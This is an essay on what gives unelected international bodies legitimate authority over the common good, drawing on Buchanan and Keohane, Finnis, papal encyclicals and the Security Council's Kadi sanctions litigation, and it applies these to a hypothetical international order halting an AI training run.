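# By What Authority? The Legitimacy of Unelected International Bodies That Judge the Common Good, and of Proposed AI Institutions

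## What it means to have authority over the common good

Some international bodies make decisions for the sake of people who never elected them. The United Nations Security Council can authorize states to use military force against another state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade rules that affect countries' wealth and how it is distributed within them. Political philosophers ask what gives such bodies the right to do this, and the same question arises for any institution that would oversee artificial intelligence. Suppose an international body orders a company to stop training an AI model because it judges that the model would endanger everyone. The company has broken no law of its own country. Why should the company comply, why should its government enforce the order, and why should anyone else respect it?

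What it means to have authority over the common good depends partly on what a body has done. "Judging the common good" can mean any of four acts, which this table lists from the weakest claim on other people to the strongest.

| Act | What the body does in the AI case | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting facts | Publishes a finding that models of this kind can help a novice attack a power grid | Belief |
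| Recommending | Advises the company to pause until outside testers have examined the model | Serious consideration |
| Setting standards | Lays down tests that every model above a certain size must pass | Adherence to a general rule |
| Forbidding | Orders this company to end this training run | Obedience |

A body that reports on a subject needs epistemic authority, the standing to be believed about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this "theoretical authority" and uses the example of a doctor, whose diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe it. To forbid something, a body needs practical authority, the standing to give directives that others have reason to follow whatever they think of the content. A panel of the world's best computer scientists might deserve belief on every technical point and still have no standing to close a laboratory.

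The two middle steps, recommendations and standards, are less clear-cut. A recommendation leaves the decision with whoever receives it. A voluntary standard can do the same, but once insurers, customers or courts treat it as a condition of doing business, a firm may find it as hard to escape as a prohibition. Many bodies also work on several steps at once. Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, describe how human rights treaty committees publish comments on what the rights mean, list violations by the states that signed, recommend remedies and require the states to reply.

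Some international bodies give permission rather than forbid or command. When the WTO finds that one state has broken its trade commitments to another, it allows but does not require the injured state to retaliate in ways that its rules would normally forbid. Christiano and Sciaraffa doubt that a permission needs less justification than an order, since these bodies change the lives of a great many people whether they enforce their rules themselves or let states do so. A permission to retaliate belongs near the forbidding end of the scale because the state facing retaliation has no more choice about it than about an order.

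### Authority, power and persuasion

The company might stop training because governments threatened to cut off its supply of chips, because its own engineers read the body's evidence and changed their minds, or because the body had the standing to decide the matter and had decided it. The company responds to authority only in the last case. In *What Is Authority?*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished authority from both force and argument. When rulers have to use force, she wrote, "authority itself has failed", and when they have to argue, they are treating the other side as equals and have suspended their authority.

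Arendt's definition is strict, since most states back their laws with police and prisons, and few people conclude that these states have no authority. A less strict view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) credits to the philosopher Leslie Green, treats threats as a backup for when guidance by authority fails. On either view, authority includes a right, whereas power is the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not.

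*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane, uses the example of a club to explain what accepting an authority means. A person who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has a reason to follow them that does not depend on their opinion of each rule. A member who thinks the ban on telephones in the dining room is pointless still has a reason to leave the telephone outside. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. A driver who would have chosen a different speed limit has the same kind of reason to obey the posted one.

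Such reasons have limits. A manager can tell an employee which task to do first, even if the employee thinks a different sequence would be more efficient. But an instruction to do something dangerous or immoral does not settle whether the employee should do it. An AI body could likewise have authority over the size of training runs but not over what a model may tell its users about politics.

Club members have a reason to obey the club's rules because they joined. The company in the example has not joined anything. Its government may have signed a treaty, but the company is not a party to it. If the company has a content-independent reason to stop, that reason must come from something other than joining, and theories of authority differ mainly over what that source is.

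They also disagree about how much authority includes. On the thinnest account, a body with authority is justified in issuing and enforcing directives, but nobody need have a duty to obey. On a fuller account, its orders can also create duties. The fullest account adds a right to rule, which other people would wrong the body by obstructing. On an intermediate account, people need not obey but must not interfere, which is usually the position of foreign governments toward a state's laws. Buchanan and Keohane think philosophers have required too much here because they had the state in mind. Global institutions generally do not wield coercive power, so their legitimacy need not include a right to use it or a strict obligation on everyone to follow every rule. It is enough that their officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that other people have moral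 reasons, independent of what the rules say, to comply or at least not to interfere. Under this standard, the AI order would give the company a reason to stop and other governments a reason not to let it relocate to their territory and carry on.

### Being legitimate and being thought legitimate

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has this right. The sociological meaning goes back to Max Weber, who held that people may believe an order is legitimate because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought this belief important because it produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does.

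A survey could measure whether people believe an AI body is legitimate, but it couldn't establish that they are right. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. One that serves a few powerful states might win general trust through good publicity, while a well-designed one might have every right to act even though people don't believe it does. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who quarrel over the WTO are typically disagreeing about its right to rule, not its popularity. The question of why the company should stop is also about the right to rule.

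Still, belief matters in practice. An international body has no police force of its own, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that such bodies will thrive only if the publics of democratic countries regard them as legitimate. Realists in international relations give a reason to doubt this. They hold that states struggle for survival and care above all about having more power than their rivals, so a state's opinion of an institution's rights has little effect on what the state does. If they are correct, an order to stop training would change little unless a strong state already wanted the same thing. That would be a serious objection to relying on the body, but it would not show that the company had no reason to comply.

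Self-interest is also not enough to make a body legitimate. A company may do better over the years by treating a body's rules as binding than by weighing each rule as it comes, but we can still ask whether the body has any right to make those rules.

### Why legitimacy asks for less than justice

Drivers care little whether everyone keeps to the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. Once a rule of the road exists, following it serves nearly everyone, and Buchanan and Keohane conclude that no question of legitimacy arises. International institutions face a harder problem. Governments may all agree that world trade needs rules, and that several possible sets would be better than none, but disagree about which to adopt, because each set suits some of them better than others and because they have different ideas of fairness. Limits on AI would raise the same problem. One government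 might want the same ceiling for every developer, while another might say that countries without powerful models deserve room to catch up.

Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for keeping legitimacy apart from justice. First, if each government supported only the institution that met its own idea of justice, no institution would have enough support to work. Second, even if everyone agreed about justice, progress towards a just world needs functioning institutions, so withholding support from every imperfect one would set back that progress. A standard of legitimacy must therefore require less than justice, and people with different moral views must be able to accept it. It must still exclude extremely unjust institutions, which have no claim on anyone's support. Buchanan and Keohane's test, the Complex Standard, falls between full justice and bare legality.

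Philosophers disagree about how legitimacy and justice are related. John Rawls held that legitimacy makes weaker demands than justice but draws on the same political values, so an institution can be legitimate but unjust, while a just institution is always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the two further. He holds that justice concerns the social order a state imposes and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it, so a state can achieve either without the other. On his view, a body could set perfectly fair limits for every AI developer without having the legitimate authority to set them.

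The difference also affects how people should object. A company that thinks a legitimate body has treated it unfairly has good reason to press for a better rule, but much less reason to ignore the existing one. If the body is illegitimate, the company can reject its claim to authority, though it may still have other reasons to stop, such as the danger of what it is doing.

### Two views of the common good

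Everything so far applies to any institution that gives orders. The body in the example also says it acts for the good of everyone, a phrase philosophers understand in at least two ways.

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called the community a "fictitious body" and said that its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". On this view, one would judge the order to stop training by adding up what the company, its investors and its future users lose, and comparing the total with what everyone gains in safety. The calculation might be very difficult, but it would be clear what one was trying to calculate.

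The other view is that some goods belong to people together and cannot be divided into private shares. As Hoipkemier (2018) reports, the philosopher Charles Taylor describes a common good in the strict sense as something good "for us", which is more than its being good for me and good for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* gives the example of academic freedom at a university. This freedom cannot be divided among the university's members, who have a special obligation to look after it because of their relationship with one another. George Duke, who defends a similar view in *The Distinctive Common Good* (2016), describes homesteaders who band together to defend their property. The group may call a member away from a farm that is under attack to hold a position that matters more for the defence of all. Duke thinks that rejecting such sacrifices means abandoning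 the traditional idea of a common good.

A follower of Bentham could send the homesteader to the same position because more farms would survive. The two views often agree about what to do, so the homesteader example doesn't show which is right. They differ over whether the sacrifice is owed because it produces a larger total or because the members have taken on a common task. On an instrumental view, which is close to the Catholic definition, the common good consists of the conditions that help people flourish.

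The choice between these views matters for an international body. Bentham's sum exists wherever there are people with interests, so we can speak of the good of the whole world. If the common good instead depends on a relationship among the members of a community, someone has to show that humanity is such a community. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that humanity is a political community. They find no worldwide public whose members regularly discuss common affairs and agree on which matters are theirs to decide together. A defender of the shared view might reply that a danger to everyone is enough to create a common task, much as the attack did for the homesteaders. This reply has some force for a catastrophe that would spare nobody, but less for slower harms that would fall mainly on certain countries or trades.

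Even people who accept the shared view disagree about how to apply it. Under what philosophers call a communal conception, citizens discussing trade rules should set aside their own industries and ask what serves the interests they all share as citizens, such as national security. Under a distributive conception, they should raise the competing interests of different groups and settle the conflict by a principle of fairness, such as one that favours the worst-off. An AI body would face this choice in deciding whether to accept a limit that protected everyone equally but cost poor countries more.

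### Why someone has to judge

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "circumstances of politics" for situations in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. In those situations, people have to settle who decides while they still disagree. A company that keeps training AI models while others argue about the danger has in effect acted on its own answer, and if the danger is real, everyone else has to live with that answer too.

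Some anarchist philosophers still think that political authority is unnecessary and gets in the way of better solutions. For AI, they might point to agreements among developers, or to pressure from customers and staff. These could reduce how often anyone needs to give an order, but they would not solve the problem of a firm that refuses to join in.

In a democratic state, elections help people live with disagreement because they assure each citizen of being treated as an equal, even when the vote goes the other way. The world as a whole has no such procedure. Buchanan and Keohane add that people are uncertain as well as divided, since they have only recently begun to think seriously about global justice and nobody can yet say with confidence which institution should be responsible for what.

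In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi warns that theorists who dwell on disagreement can forget that the other half of Waldron's description, the wish to decide things together, is fragile. A political community with that wish, he argues, is itself an achievement and needs continual support. One can more or less take the wish for granted within most states, but not between them, where a government may deny that the training of AI models inside its borders is a matter for common decision.

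### Unelected and not sovereign

Critics of international bodies often combine two separate complaints, that nobody elected these bodies and that they override national sovereignty. The first is about how people come to hold power. No electorate chose them, and none can vote them out. The second is about the rank and reach of the power itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. "Supreme" means that a sovereign answers to no one higher, unlike a police chief or a company director. "Within a territory" means that people come under a sovereign because of where they live, whatever their religion, family or nation.

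An absolute monarch is sovereign but unelected, and a city council is elected but not sovereign. Most domestic courts and central banks are neither, but they belong to a state that has both elections and sovereignty. Voters in a typical democracy do not choose the head of the central bank, but they do choose the parliament that can rewrite the central bank's governing law, and the state's courts and police can act against a commercial bank that defies a lawful order. Even within a state, the link between voters and officials can become very weak. Buchanan and Keohane point out that much of what a modern state does never comes before voters, and that international institutions make the chain between citizen and official even longer.

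States claim supreme authority over almost any subject. They create international bodies by treaty, and the treaty fixes what each body may deal with. An international body typically claims the last word only on its own subject, but subjects overlap. Christiano and Sciaraffa imagine that the WTO requires a state to enforce patents in a way that conflicts with what human rights committees recommend about health care. Within a state, a higher court could settle such a conflict, but among international bodies there is often nobody to do it. An AI body that wanted to stop the export of certain models could come into conflict with a trade body in the same way.

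Sovereignty can also be partial. Member states of the European Union govern their own defence but have given up sole control over trade, and many of them over their currency. The Union also has an elected parliament, which is why the word "usually" is needed. A body with worldwide membership would have to reach the AI company through the company's government. If that government told the company to carry on, the company would face two conflicting claims to its obedience, and only the government would have police to enforce its claim.

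Defenders of international bodies have proposed several grounds on which a body without elections or sovereignty might still have authority:

- Some dangers need a common response, and a body that can organize one has authority because of that need.
- A body has authority over states because they consented to it, usually by signing a treaty.
- On Joseph Raz's service conception, people should obey an authority if they will follow their own reasons better by obeying than by deciding for themselves.
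- An institution is legitimate if it meets a minimum public standard that people with different ideas of justice can all accept.
- Scientists who work carefully and independently earn the standing to be believed, and governments ought to take their findings into account.
- Elected governments can delegate limited powers to an unelected agency, whose authority then derives from theirs.
- Private firms can bind themselves, by promising to keep within limits that no government has imposed.
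- On the democratic account, a body may rule only if the people under it have some share in controlling it.

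## The popes' case for a world public authority

Catholic thinkers have developed in detail the idea that a common need can give rise to authority. They rely on natural law, the view that people can discover through reason what is good for them, and that the moral principles they find this way hold for everyone, whatever governments enact. Three popes have applied this view to the whole world in encyclicals, the formal letters in which popes teach. The popes argue that people share goods, such as peace, which they can secure only by acting together, and that to act together people need someone to decide what each of them should do. If the good concerns the whole world, the popes conclude, that authority must be worldwide too. None of the three suggested that the Church should hold it.

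### From shared goods to a common authority

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whom this tradition relies most, defined law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made and promulgated by whoever has care of the community. This definition excludes arbitrary orders, commands that enrich only the ruler, and secret rules. A sensible, public rule from someone who does not have care of the community is only advice. Aquinas thought that care of the community belongs to the whole people or to someone who acts on their behalf. An international order to stop training an AI model could meet the other conditions fairly easily, but it is much harder to say who has care of humanity.

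The definition also leaves open why people should obey a law they think is mistaken. The legal philosopher John Finnis (1985) took up this problem in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, disputing Joseph Raz's argument that people have no general duty to obey the law, even in a good society. In Raz's example, if enough people stop polluting a river, the water will be clean, so each person has a moral reason to do their part. The law can help by announcing what everyone's part is and by punishing those who would not otherwise contribute. But Raz thought the moral reason came entirely from people's cooperation, and would be just as strong if enthusiasts had persuaded everyone to cooperate or if the habit had developed by itself.

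Finnis replied that Raz had assumed an agreement that may not exist. A farmer on the riverbank may honestly judge that clean water is not worth the cost of disposing of waste in other ways, especially while foreign competitors face no such rule. A law gives this farmer sufficient reason to change, whereas a publicity campaign or a growing habit among the neighbours does not. Because other people obey laws, including laws they dislike, the farmer's buildings are safe, buyers pay for the crops and the state supports farm prices. It would be unfair to take these benefits while refusing this burden. The farmer also thinks that votes by elected representatives are a fair way to settle national questions, and expects the losing side to comply. Finnis calls the law a "seamless web" because its subjects may not choose which parts to obey.

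This example draws on a general account of authority as the capacity to solve coordination problems. In his earlier book *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis argued that a group can choose how to coordinate its action only by unanimity or by authority. Unanimity is rare in any large group, even when its members are clever and well-meaning, because such people can usually think of several reasonable plans.

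This account has two weaknesses when applied to the world. First, as Raz points out, people often solve coordination problems through custom or persuasion, without a government, so supporters of a world authority have to show that these methods fail. Second, although governments benefit from one another's compliance with rules on aviation, post and trade, they can usually join one treaty and decline the next, which a farmer cannot do with statutes. A new AI agency with a single task would offer its members little besides the safety it promised, so a government that doubted the danger would have few other benefits to reciprocate.

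### *Pacem in Terris* and the limits of diplomacy

In *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), published six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII (1963) argued that the world had reached a point where the other methods failed. He began with authority inside a state. He argued that a society cannot hold together unless someone directs it, so authority has its source in human nature, and therefore in God, who made human beings social. This origin also limits authority. Civil authorities exist only to achieve the common good, and a decree that violates the moral order or human rights does not bind anyone in conscience. He quoted Aquinas, who called an unjust law "an act of violence". He also thought a government that rules mainly by threats and rewards gives people no effective reason to work for the common good, because authority is "before all else a moral force".

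He then turned to relations between states, whose economies and security had become so closely connected that none could properly pursue its interests alone. Rulers had once looked after the good of the whole human family well enough through meetings and treaties, but now they largely failed, however often they met. John XXIII attributed this to their equal footing, which left none with enough authority to settle a question for the rest, and not to bad faith. The arms race was his main example of a danger this arrangement could not remove. Whenever one country built up its forces, others did the same, and people everywhere lived in fear. He concluded that worldwide problems require a public authority with worldwide reach, and that the moral order itself demands one.

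The conclusion depends on a claim about what diplomacy can do, and the evidence for it is mixed. Four months after the encyclical, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty, without a world authority, that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the treaty did not end the arms race, and later agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals have proved easy to abandon. Negotiation between equals seems able to secure some worldwide goods and not others, so a world authority has to be justified separately for each danger.

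John XXIII wrote that the authority must be set up "with the consent of all nations", because if powerful states imposed it, others would fear that it served the interests of a few, and this fear would undermine its work. He thought nations were right to resist an authority imposed this way. The world authority must also be impartial and make the rights of the human person its special aim. It must respect subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should not take over what a lower one can do well, which Pope Pius XI had set out systematically in 1931. It would therefore deal only with problems too grave, vast and urgent for individual states, and would create conditions in which governments, citizens and the groups between them could do their own work more securely.

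The same encyclical that demands consent also rejects the view that human will is the primary and only source of a government's authority. The two positions are compatible if people need a government whether or not they agree to one, and their consent determines who governs and under what rules.

### Benedict XVI and an authority with "real teeth"

During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, Benedict XVI (2009) renewed the proposal in *Caritas in Veritate* and made it more ambitious. He wanted to reform the United Nations and the international economic institutions so that the idea of a family of nations could "acquire real teeth", and he saw an "urgent need of a true world political authority". Its tasks would include managing the global economy, bringing about disarmament, securing food supplies, protecting the environment and regulating migration. Everyone would have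 to recognise it, and it would need the power to make all parties comply with its decisions. He feared that without such an authority, the balance of power among the strongest nations would shape international law.

C-Fam's *Is Benedict in Favor of World Government?*, a briefing by a Catholic advocacy group that follows the United Nations, reported a general view among observers that the passage might prove historic. Benedict XVI was in favour of world government if the term means a body whose decisions bind even the governments that dislike them, provided that law regulates the body and that it respects subsidiarity. He opposed a single state that would replace the existing ones. Earlier in the encyclical he warned of "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature" and said that, to avoid it, the governance of globalization must have several layers that work together.

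Subsidiarity, as he explained it, both keeps power local and helps people who cannot manage something by themselves. The help should aim to make them independent. He paired subsidiarity with solidarity, people's shared responsibility for one another. Without solidarity, subsidiarity leaves everyone to look after themselves, and solidarity needs subsidiarity to keep it from becoming paternalism. A poor country that could not examine a powerful AI model on its own could thus cite subsidiarity when asking for help, while a country with good laboratories could cite it to keep control of its own tests.

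The long list of tasks makes this principle hard to apply. No single government can bring about worldwide disarmament, but governments can do a great deal on their own about migration or economic recovery, and their citizens disagree sharply about both. Benedict XVI did not explain who would decide which parts of these subjects need a world authority. The authority could keep enlarging its own powers if the decision were left to it, while states deciding for themselves could withhold any subject on which they expected to lose.

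### What Leo XIV asks for

The most recent of the three encyclicals, Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026, is about artificial intelligence. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, had defined the common good as the social conditions that allow people to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. Leo starts from this definition and adds a "plus" that comes from the way people's actions affect and support one another. For him, the common good is more than a list of conditions, the total of individual benefits (Bentham's view) or the overlap between people's interests. Public trust in what people see and hear is an example. If everyone bought software that detected fake videos, each buyer would be better protected, but they would still lack a public debate in which people could rely on one another's word.

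Leo then says that pursuing the common good gives life to a people. If so, working together might in time make humanity the political community that Buchanan and Keohane could not find. Leo admits that people differ in ideology and interests, but thinks dialogue can still produce basic agreements. He offers this as a hope, and only a record of successful cooperation could show that it holds for the whole world.

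Leo XIV invites everyone to think of ways of cooperating and of "more effective international institutions" that would protect the global common good without erasing the differences between peoples. He refers to institutions in the plural rather than to a single world authority. He calls international organizations, especially the United Nations, essential instruments, and says that their present weaknesses show the need for profound reforms. He thinks technical adjustments will not be enough, because the trouble also lies in a crisis of convictions and values. He wants international rules to restrain the use of AI in war, and he regrets that states weaken or bypass the courts that should settle their disputes.

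In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo does not repeat the call for a single world authority. His history of Catholic social teaching summarises *Pacem in Terris* and *Caritas in Veritate* without mentioning that proposal. He also does not describe a new body with the power to make every state comply, so citing the encyclical as a papal demand for a world AI regulator overstates it. The omission does not mean that Leo has withdrawn the older teaching, since he presents his encyclical as a continuation of the tradition and rejects nothing in his predecessors' proposal. He gives no reason for leaving it out, but he may have thought it unrealistic, since he writes that states often lack the will to support or reform the institutions they already have, or to recognise their moral authority.

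Leo XIV's treatment of subsidiarity is more original. Earlier popes worried mainly that the state, or a world authority, would absorb the work of families, associations and local communities. Leo argues that in digital life the highest level "is not the State" but the large economic and technological companies, which decide who has access to a service, what people see there and how they can interact. He concludes that subsidiarity bars these companies from imposing such decisions from above, in secret and alone. They owe the people below them transparency, independent checks, fair access to data and a way to challenge decisions. He also says that states and transnational institutions should make rules that give schools, universities, religious bodies and local associations a voice.

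For Leo, subsidiarity means keeping decisions close to the people they affect. An AI developer might claim that the principle favours leaving decisions to the firm, which knows its models better than any distant agency could, but a company that sets the terms for hundreds of millions of users is very far from them. Leo also denies that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He thinks that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people determine what counts as moral, so he wants an open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers use.

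These demands would also restrain a public regulator. Leo XIV does not want communities to passively receive decisions made elsewhere, or to have a role only after others have set the standards. An agency that wrote every AI rule for the whole world would not meet these demands. Under subsidiarity, a world agency might limit the most dangerous training runs, because a mistake in one country could harm all the others, while a school would still decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot.

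### Why need does not pick out a ruler

Even if the danger from AI requires a worldwide authority, that need does not establish which body should hold the authority. Two rival groups of states might each found an agency, and both agencies might send orders to the same company. Each could cite the need for coordination, which would support both equally.

St Paul taught that all power comes from God. John XXIII quoted John Chrysostom, a bishop of the early Church, who took this to be about authority itself, not individual rulers. The pope added that people may choose their rulers, their type of government and the limits on its power. At the world level, the consent of nations would settle these matters.

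This reply works well until a powerful state refuses. If every nation must agree, any one of them can block an authority that, according to the pope, the moral order demands. If the others go ahead, they may lack the one member whose cooperation they need most. For example, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021 with the support of more than seventy countries, but Leo XIV fears that it will remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have stayed out. An AI treaty would have the same defect if it left out the countries where the leading developers work.

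Finnis gave a different reply in his 1980 book. He argued that if a community needs coordination and people will in fact generally follow the directions of a certain person or body, that fact gives the person or body authority, even without anyone's prior consent, an election or a treaty. For example, a bystander might start directing traffic after a road accident. Once most drivers are following the bystander's signals, the others have good reason to follow them too, because a second set of signals would cause more crashes.

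But among states, the body that can secure the most compliance will often be the one that the strongest states support. John XXIII thought nations were right to resist that kind of authority. A body's ability to coordinate people shows that it could do the job, but we would still have to ask, following Aquinas, whether it was doing the job for the common good. If a worldwide need is real, the argument gives governments a duty to try to build a suitable institution and a reason not to sabotage one that works fairly. It does not give any existing body the right to command an AI company merely because the danger is great.

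### Judging the good without agreeing about it

Even a body that every nation had agreed on would still have to judge what is good for everyone. We can recognise a good chess player without playing well ourselves, because we agree on what counts as winning. People don't agree on what the common good is, so they may have no shared way to recognise a good judge of it.

The encyclicals contain examples of the problem. Benedict XVI condemned research that destroys human embryos as one of the ways a society loses respect for human life. A scientist who thinks such research saves lives would not trust a world authority that shared Benedict's idea of human development. Benedict also wrote that those with political power need to discern what different cultures and religions contribute to the human community, and that Christianity contains the criterion for doing so. Many Hindus, Muslims and atheists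 would not accept that criterion as neutral.

His answer was that all human beings share a nature, and that reason can recognise the moral law that belongs to that nature. He saw evidence for this in the way different cultures have come to similar moral views. This has some merit, since moral traditions that disagree about God and the family still condemn murder. But people can share principles and disagree about how to apply them. Finnis, who defends natural law himself, follows Aquinas in holding that there are many basic human goods, all equally fundamental, and no single natural end that unifies social life. He criticises philosophers who treat politics as a craft with a known product, like making an omelet from a recipe. Two governments may both value life and knowledge and still disagree about how much medical research to give up for a smaller chance of an AI disaster.

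Human rights might provide a more modest standard. John XXIII welcomed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a step towards a legal and political order for the world, though he acknowledged justified objections to some of its points. Rights are also a better guide to what a regulator must not do to people than to where it should set a limit on computing power.

The better reply is that people don't need a shared measure. The farmer in Finnis's example has enough reason to obey if the legislators decided by a fair method and the farmer benefits when other people obey, whether or not the farmer believes they are good judges of rivers. This reply is more convincing than the appeal to moral convergence because it assumes that people will disagree. But it also makes a body's authority depend more on fair procedures than on wisdom, and the procedures available at the world level are much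 less fair than those of a state with an elected legislature. Leo XIV calls for open discussion and for communities to take part, but he does not say how to reach a decision when the participants still disagree.

The difficulty would be smaller for a body with a narrow task. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, so a body that existed only to prevent a few such catastrophes could win support from many moral traditions. An authority charged with Benedict XVI's "integral human development" could not expect such broad support. But even the narrow body would have to decide how much risk is too much. A government that hoped for great medical benefits from AI might reasonably set a different limit, and it would then be in the farmer's position without most of the farmer's reasons to comply.

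## The Security Council's sanctions lists and the limits of state consent

John XXIII wanted a world authority to have the consent of all nations, and Benedict XVI wanted it to be able to make them comply. The United Nations Security Council comes closer to having both than any other existing body. Almost every state has accepted the United Nations Charter, a treaty signed in 1945, and has thereby promised to carry out the Council's decisions. On the consent account of authority, this promise gives the Council the right to issue orders.

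Since 1999 the Council has sanctioned named individuals as well as governments. One of those individuals, a Saudi businessman called Yassin Abdullah Kadi, had never agreed to obey the Council. His dispute over the sanctions lasted almost twelve years and brought the Council into conflict with the European Union's highest court.

### What states agreed to

Under the Charter of the United Nations, fifteen states sit on the Security Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any decision that goes beyond procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting no.

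In Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree that it acts on their behalf. Article 39 lets the Council decide whether a threat to peace exists. The Charter does not define such a threat, so the Council can apply the term to dangers that nobody foresaw in 1945. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override those under any other treaty.

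Suppose the Council decided that a company's AI training run threatened international peace and ordered all UN members to help stop it. The company's government would have a legal duty to comply, even if it had no seat on the Council and did not believe the danger was real. It could not object that the matter was domestic, because the Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not apply to these enforcement measures. If the company were American or Chinese, however, its government could have vetoed the order as a permanent member of the Council.

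The Charter also requires the Council to act in accordance with the purposes of the United Nations, which include respect for human rights. But it gives no court the power to strike down a Council decision that ignores those purposes.

### Kadi's name on the list

In Resolution 1267, of 15 October 1999, the Council demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. It ordered all states to freeze Taliban funds and created a committee of its fifteen members to run the sanctions. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and to anyone the committee designated as his associate. The committee drew up its list from information that states and regional organizations provided.

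The committee added Kadi to its list on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of September 11. Two days later the European Community, the part of today's EU that then handled trade and economic sanctions, copied his name into its own law, freezing his assets in Europe from 20 October. In November the committee listed Al Barakaat International Foundation, which had an address in a suburb of Stockholm. The Security Council later allowed governments to release money for food, rent, medicine and lawyers unless the committee objected.

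Kadi could not sue the Security Council in any court, so he challenged the European regulation. On 21 September 2005 the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against him. It reasoned that the Charter put the Council's decisions above the member states' other treaty duties, including those under the European treaties. It also reasoned that the Community had no discretion to change the committee's decision, so judging the regulation would amount to judging the Council. The court allowed one exception, for *jus cogens*, the few rules that no state may depart from, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but it found that the Council had not broken any of them.

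The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned this ruling on 3 September 2008. Its judgment, which NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008) reproduces, distinguishes the Council's resolution from the European regulation that put it into effect. The judges said they could not review the resolution, and that annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. But the regulation was a European law, and European laws must respect fundamental rights. No international agreement could change that, because respect for those rights was part of the Community's constitution. The judges added that the Charter leaves each state free to choose how it carries out the Council's decisions, so it does not rule out review by the state's own courts.

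The British government had argued that Charter duties took priority even over constitutional principles. The European Commission had argued more moderately that judges should not intervene as long as the United Nations offered people an acceptable hearing. The Court therefore looked at what the United Nations offered. A listed person could by then send a request for removal to an office called the focal point. But the committee decided by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members could keep a name on the list. Applicants could not appear before the committee or send a lawyer, and it did not have to show them the evidence or explain a refusal.

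The judges accepted much of the case for the sanctions. They agreed that the authorities need not warn people before freezing their money, since a warning would give them time to move it, and that some evidence might have to stay secret. They also thought that freezing a suspect's assets could be a justified restriction on property. But after almost seven years the European authorities still had not told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not answer it and no court could check it. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, but kept its effects in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the procedure. It added that the freeze might still prove justified.

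The Commission obtained a summary of the committee's reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and relisted him in November 2008. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the European Union and the United Kingdom appealed. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals and went further than it had in 2008, holding that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a listing has a solid basis in fact, and that the authorities must prove their allegations. If the authorities cannot safely show some evidence to the listed person, they can show it to the judges, who decide how much weight it deserves. The Commission had only the committee's summary, and the Court found one allegation too vague to answer and no evidence to support the others.

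By then the Security Council's own committee had taken Kadi off its list, in October 2012, after a review by a new official, the Ombudsperson.

### The Ombudsperson

The Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, in Resolution 1904. The Ombudsperson receives requests for removal, gathers information from governments, speaks with the person concerned and reports to the committee. At first the report could only set out the arguments, but since a 2011 resolution the Ombudsperson has also made recommendations. A recommendation to remove a name takes effect after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Under the old procedure a single government could keep a person on the list. Now it must persuade the other fourteen or take the dispute to the Council, where a permanent member can use its veto.

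By March 2024, the process had produced 100 decisions, 70 granting the request and 30 refusing it (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). Many people therefore stayed on the list without sufficient reason until someone independent reviewed their cases. The 70 per cent success rate does not measure how often the committee was wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has broken with al-Qaida can succeed even if the original listing was correct.

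The Ombudsperson is still not a court. In *Open Briefing to Member States*, Malanjum (2022) said he came to the post after almost three decades as a judge in Malaysia. The post gave him much less independence than a judge has. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained that he did not manage his own support staff, who belonged to a department of the UN Secretariat. He also lacked a United Nations travel document, which made it riskier to visit petitioners in countries that do not recognise UN immunities without one. He depended on governments for secret evidence, which they could refuse to share. When a request fails, the office never reveals the applicant's name, so outsiders cannot easily examine the refusals.

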